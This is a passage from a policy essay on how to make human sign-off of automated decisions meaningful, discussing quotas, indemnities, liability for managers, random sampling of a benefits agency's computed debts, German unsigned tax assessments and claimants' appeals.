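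A California law in force since 2022 bars warehouse employers from disciplining workers for missing a quota that would prevent them from taking their breaks or following safety law. A legislature could similarly bar employers from disciplining a signer for missing a quota that leaves less time than the employer's own procedure requires. The employer would then have to openly shorten the procedure, lower the quota or stop enforcing it.

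Employers can still quietly punish officers who refuse, by not renewing their contracts or by giving them worse shifts. To detect this, the agency would have to compare what happens to officers who often refuse with what happens to those who rarely do. It would also need a way to deal with an officer who refuses too much. A fair test is whether she had reasonable grounds for her refusals, even if many of the outputs she refused were correct.

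### A signature that states what was checked

The sign-off could replace "Approved" with a statement such as "I compared the claimant's declared income with the employer's records. I did not check how the program calculated the debt." The complaints manager could then ask whether the officer had made that comparison, and take questions about the calculation to the people who own the program.

eCFR applies a similar idea to laboratory reports. When a report needs a supervisor's review, only the supervisor who performed that review may authorise the electronic signature. Government accounts show what can happen without such a link. GAO found that detailed checks had generally not taken place, so that agency heads, "knowingly or unknowingly", had been certifying account balances that were unsupported or wrong.

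Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers and regulators to state what role a human should play whenever they require one. Regulators who don't want to choose a role could make the companies that design or use the system say what they expect the human to do. Someone who is there to correct errors needs the power to change the result, while someone who is there to explain the decision needs to understand it but may not need to change it. A company that describes the role accurately could get lighter scrutiny, and one that misdescribes it could face fines or a presumption of bad faith. Crootof and colleagues doubt that many designers would admit to having hired someone to absorb liability, but a false description would be useful evidence for the officer who signed off if there is a later dispute.

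Precise wording is easy to add to a sign-off form, but it doesn't give the signer more time to check. Jeffrey Stephan signed mortgage affidavits that listed specific checks he hadn't made. Narrow statements can also leave nobody vouching for the whole process, because each person vouches only for a small part. The form should therefore name the person responsible for whatever the signer didn't check.

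### Indemnity

An indemnity leaves the officer legally liable but makes her agency pay. It is one of the easiest designs to adopt among those that help signers, because the agency only has to make a binding promise and set money aside.

This protection can be almost complete for American police officers. *Police Indemnification* (2014), Joanna Schwartz's study of civil rights cases in 44 large jurisdictions, found that officers personally paid about 0.02% of the more than $730 million that plaintiffs recovered. Critics argue that this weakens officers' incentive to obey the law. Schwartz's figures cover only who paid, so they can't settle whether officers would have behaved better if they had paid more.

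An indemnity's conditions matter as much as its size. If it covers only employees who follow company procedure, and the officer's procedure requires a 12-minute check that her quota leaves no time for, she loses her cover on most cases. The indemnity should apply unless she acted dishonestly or was grossly careless. Even that indemnity won't protect her job, and it helps the next claimant only if the agency fixes the program to avoid the cost.

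An indemnity can defeat the purpose of a penalty when it covers the people who control the process. The court was right to bar the Hanna law firm's partners from being reimbursed, because they had controlled the number of lawsuits and the staff who prepared them.

### Liability for the people who set the conditions

American payment law long held signers responsible for the consequences of a heavy workload. GAO, citing its own 1961 ruling, held that "press of work" does not relieve a certifying officer of her legal responsibilities. Under a rule that moved liability, responsibility would instead depend on who set her workload.

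Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does something similar for driving. When an authorised self-driving system is in control, the person in the driver's seat will generally be immune from prosecution for how the car drives, and the company behind the system will answer to the regulator. The person must still take over when the system issues a valid request, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. The government has planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027, so there is little experience of how this division of responsibility works. The Act would at least have made Uber's part in a crash like the one in Tempe harder to overlook.

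In an office, the equivalent would be to name one person responsible for the program and another for the quota, each liable for failing to take reasonable care, much as senior managers in British banks are for the areas they run. The officer's lawyers would need to know what those people had assumed about her. Crootof and colleagues describe a useful model in American railway regulation, which requires companies to write down their assumptions about how people will perform so that they can be tested later. Having to write that an officer can verify a wage history in 63 seconds might also make a manager reconsider before signing.

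Such rules are expensive, and Crootof and colleagues acknowledge that the burden may be too heavy where mistakes don't threaten lives. Managers can also set the pace without a written quota by praising the fastest staff. In 2024 California's labor commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas, and Amazon replied that it had no fixed quotas. A law of this kind should be based on how many cases people actually process and what happens to the slowest.

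The owner could end up in the same position as the officer. A director who is answerable for 50 programs and has no budget to repair any of them cannot refuse either. She should be liable only for systems she has the power to stop.

### Removing the signature: an illustration

Suppose the agency can't afford twelve officers and has only one, who can properly review 35 of the day's 400 cases. In a hypothetical redesign, the agency stops asking her to approve the other 365.

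1. The agency picks 35 cases at random each day, before any letters go out.
2. The officer opens the wage records for those cases and approves, corrects or disputes each debt. Her sign-off states what she compared.
3. The other 365 letters go out in the agency's name, with a notice that a computer calculated the debt and nobody reviewed it.
4. If a claimant objects, the agency suspends the deductions and an officer reviews the case in full.
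5. If the sample reveals a fault in the program, the agency stops the affected letters and searches its earlier cases for the same fault.

If 2% of the outputs are wrong, the chance that all 35 sampled cases are correct is 0.98³⁵, or about 49%. The sample therefore has a 51% chance of containing at least one error. Over five days the officer reviews 175 cases, and the chance rises to 97%.

These are the chances that the sample contains an error, and she still has to recognise it. In the studies Elsheikh describes, most of the abnormalities screeners missed were visible in at least one of the areas the device had shown them. If the officer recognises 80% of errors, her chance of finding at least one is about 43% in a day and 94% in five. If she recognises half, her chances are about 30% and 83%. If the records are wrong and she has nothing else to compare them with, she could review cases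 for years without finding anything.

The sample does much less for each person affected. About 40 of the week's 2,000 debts are wrong, and on average the sample includes 3.5 of those, so the other 36 or 37 go out. A claimant with a wrong debt has less than a 9% chance that anyone will look at it before the letter is sent. If the program always misreads redundancy payments, finding one case lets the agency search for the rest, but finding an employer's typing error in one worker's wages helps only that worker.

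A single error is also weak evidence of how often the program fails. A program that is wrong only 0.5% of the time has a 58% chance of producing at least one error in a week's sample. The Joint Financial Management Improvement Program proposed that agencies agree in advance on a tolerable error rate. Suppose the benefits agency tolerates 1% and pauses the program if the officer finds 12 or more errors in a four-week sample of 700 cases. If she recognises every error, the agency would pause a program with a 1% error rate about 5% of the time, and one with a 2% error rate about three-quarters of the time. The agency would also be accepting four wrong debts a day, and its leaders should make that decision publicly.

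If ten claimants object each day, the officer spends two hours reviewing their objections and has time to sample only 25 cases. The chance that her sample contains an error falls to 40% a day and 92% a week. An agency that gives the same officer objections as an extra duty will gradually lose its check on the program.

American payment law has used part of this design for decades. GAO ruled in 1963 that officers who relied on sampling remained liable unless a law authorised sampling. Congress passed such a law the following year for payments under $100. The current version, *Audits by agencies* in the U.S. Code, protects only the officers, so people who received money they weren't owed still have to return it.

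GAO's *GSA's Post-Payment Examination of Utility Invoices by Statistical Sampling* called for a documented sampling plan that covered every invoice not fully audited and concentrated on the greatest risks. The benefits agency could follow that advice by adding a second group of unusually large debts. It should keep the random group separate, because errors among the largest debts don't show how often the program is wrong overall.

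Since 2017, German tax offices have been able to issue assessments that no official has handled and that need not carry an official's signature or name. The law requires the offices to send enough randomly chosen cases to officials for a full review, and lets officials select others. Unlike in the benefits case, taxpayers supply many of the figures and can often spot a mistake in the result.

### Would protected signers become careless?

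People who defend personal liability can fairly object that most of these designs remove the officer's reason to check. An officer with no liability, no supervisor interested in accuracy and a full indemnity could approve everything without checking. The experiments on students also found that accountability for accuracy reduced errors.

A sign-off design can protect refusals more than approvals. An officer who refuses in good faith should face no penalty, even if the output was correct. An officer who approves should still be liable for a false statement about what she checked, and for carelessness in the cases she had time to review. The sampling statute works roughly this way, since it protects only officers who act in good faith. The Joint Financial Management Improvement Program would also have let officers rely on assurances about the system while keeping them liable for their own negligence.

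A manager can also judge much more easily whether she was careless when she handles 35 cases a day. The manager can recheck a few of her files, look at the planted errors and discuss what she missed. At 400 a day, the manager can't tell a careless officer from a careful one, because both approve nearly everything. Reducing her liability for cases she can't examine therefore does little to make her less careful, while removing it for cases she can examine might make her much less careful.

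The agency could become careless instead. Chiodo and colleagues warn that people may rely too much on the machine while its designers rely too much on people to keep it safe. Taking the officer's name off unreviewed letters ends the designers' overreliance on people, but only if the agency pays for its errors. If wrong debts cost the agency nothing, it saves eleven salaries and can no longer blame an officer, but it gains no reason to fix the program.

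### Who would hear an appeal?

The claimant worries instead that without the officer's name on the letter, she will have no one to write to. A letter from "the agency" may lead to a phone queue, and she needs an answer quickly because she has lost part of her income.

The German rules show that the claimant's right to appeal doesn't have to depend on a signature. The letter could instead name someone who can open the wage records, suspend or cancel the debt, and order a correction. That would help the claimant more than the signature of a benefits officer who could do none of those things when she approved the original decision.

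But an appeal helps only people who make one. Cigna expected 5% of people to appeal its bulk denials. If the same share of the 36 or 37 people who receive a wrong debt each week appealed, fewer than two would have it reviewed on appeal. So once the agency finds a fault, it must search for similar cases itself and repay people who never complained.

For some decisions, even a good appeal comes too late. A wrongly deducted £100 can be returned, although the claimant may have missed her rent in the meantime. A prisoner can't get back a year she should have spent at home, and a patient may not recover from going without treatment. Removing the signature from decisions like these would make the record accurate, but it wouldn't protect the people affected. An organisation that can't afford to review such decisions properly should automate fewer of them.

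| Failed test | Designs that address it |
|---|---|
| Information | Access to the underlying records; a signature that states what was checked; planted errors to reveal what reviewers can't see |
| Time | A caseload limit based on measured review time; random samples in place of blanket approval; liability for whoever sets the quota |
| Authority | A "disputed" status that stops the decision; a stated role with the powers it requires |
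| An available "no" | Recorded "disputed" and "not reviewed" options |
| Bearable cost | Equal effort for approval and refusal; credit for the time a refusal takes; protection from penalties; indemnity against legal costs |
| Any test the organisation can't fix | No individual signature, with the organisation openly liable and a working appeal |
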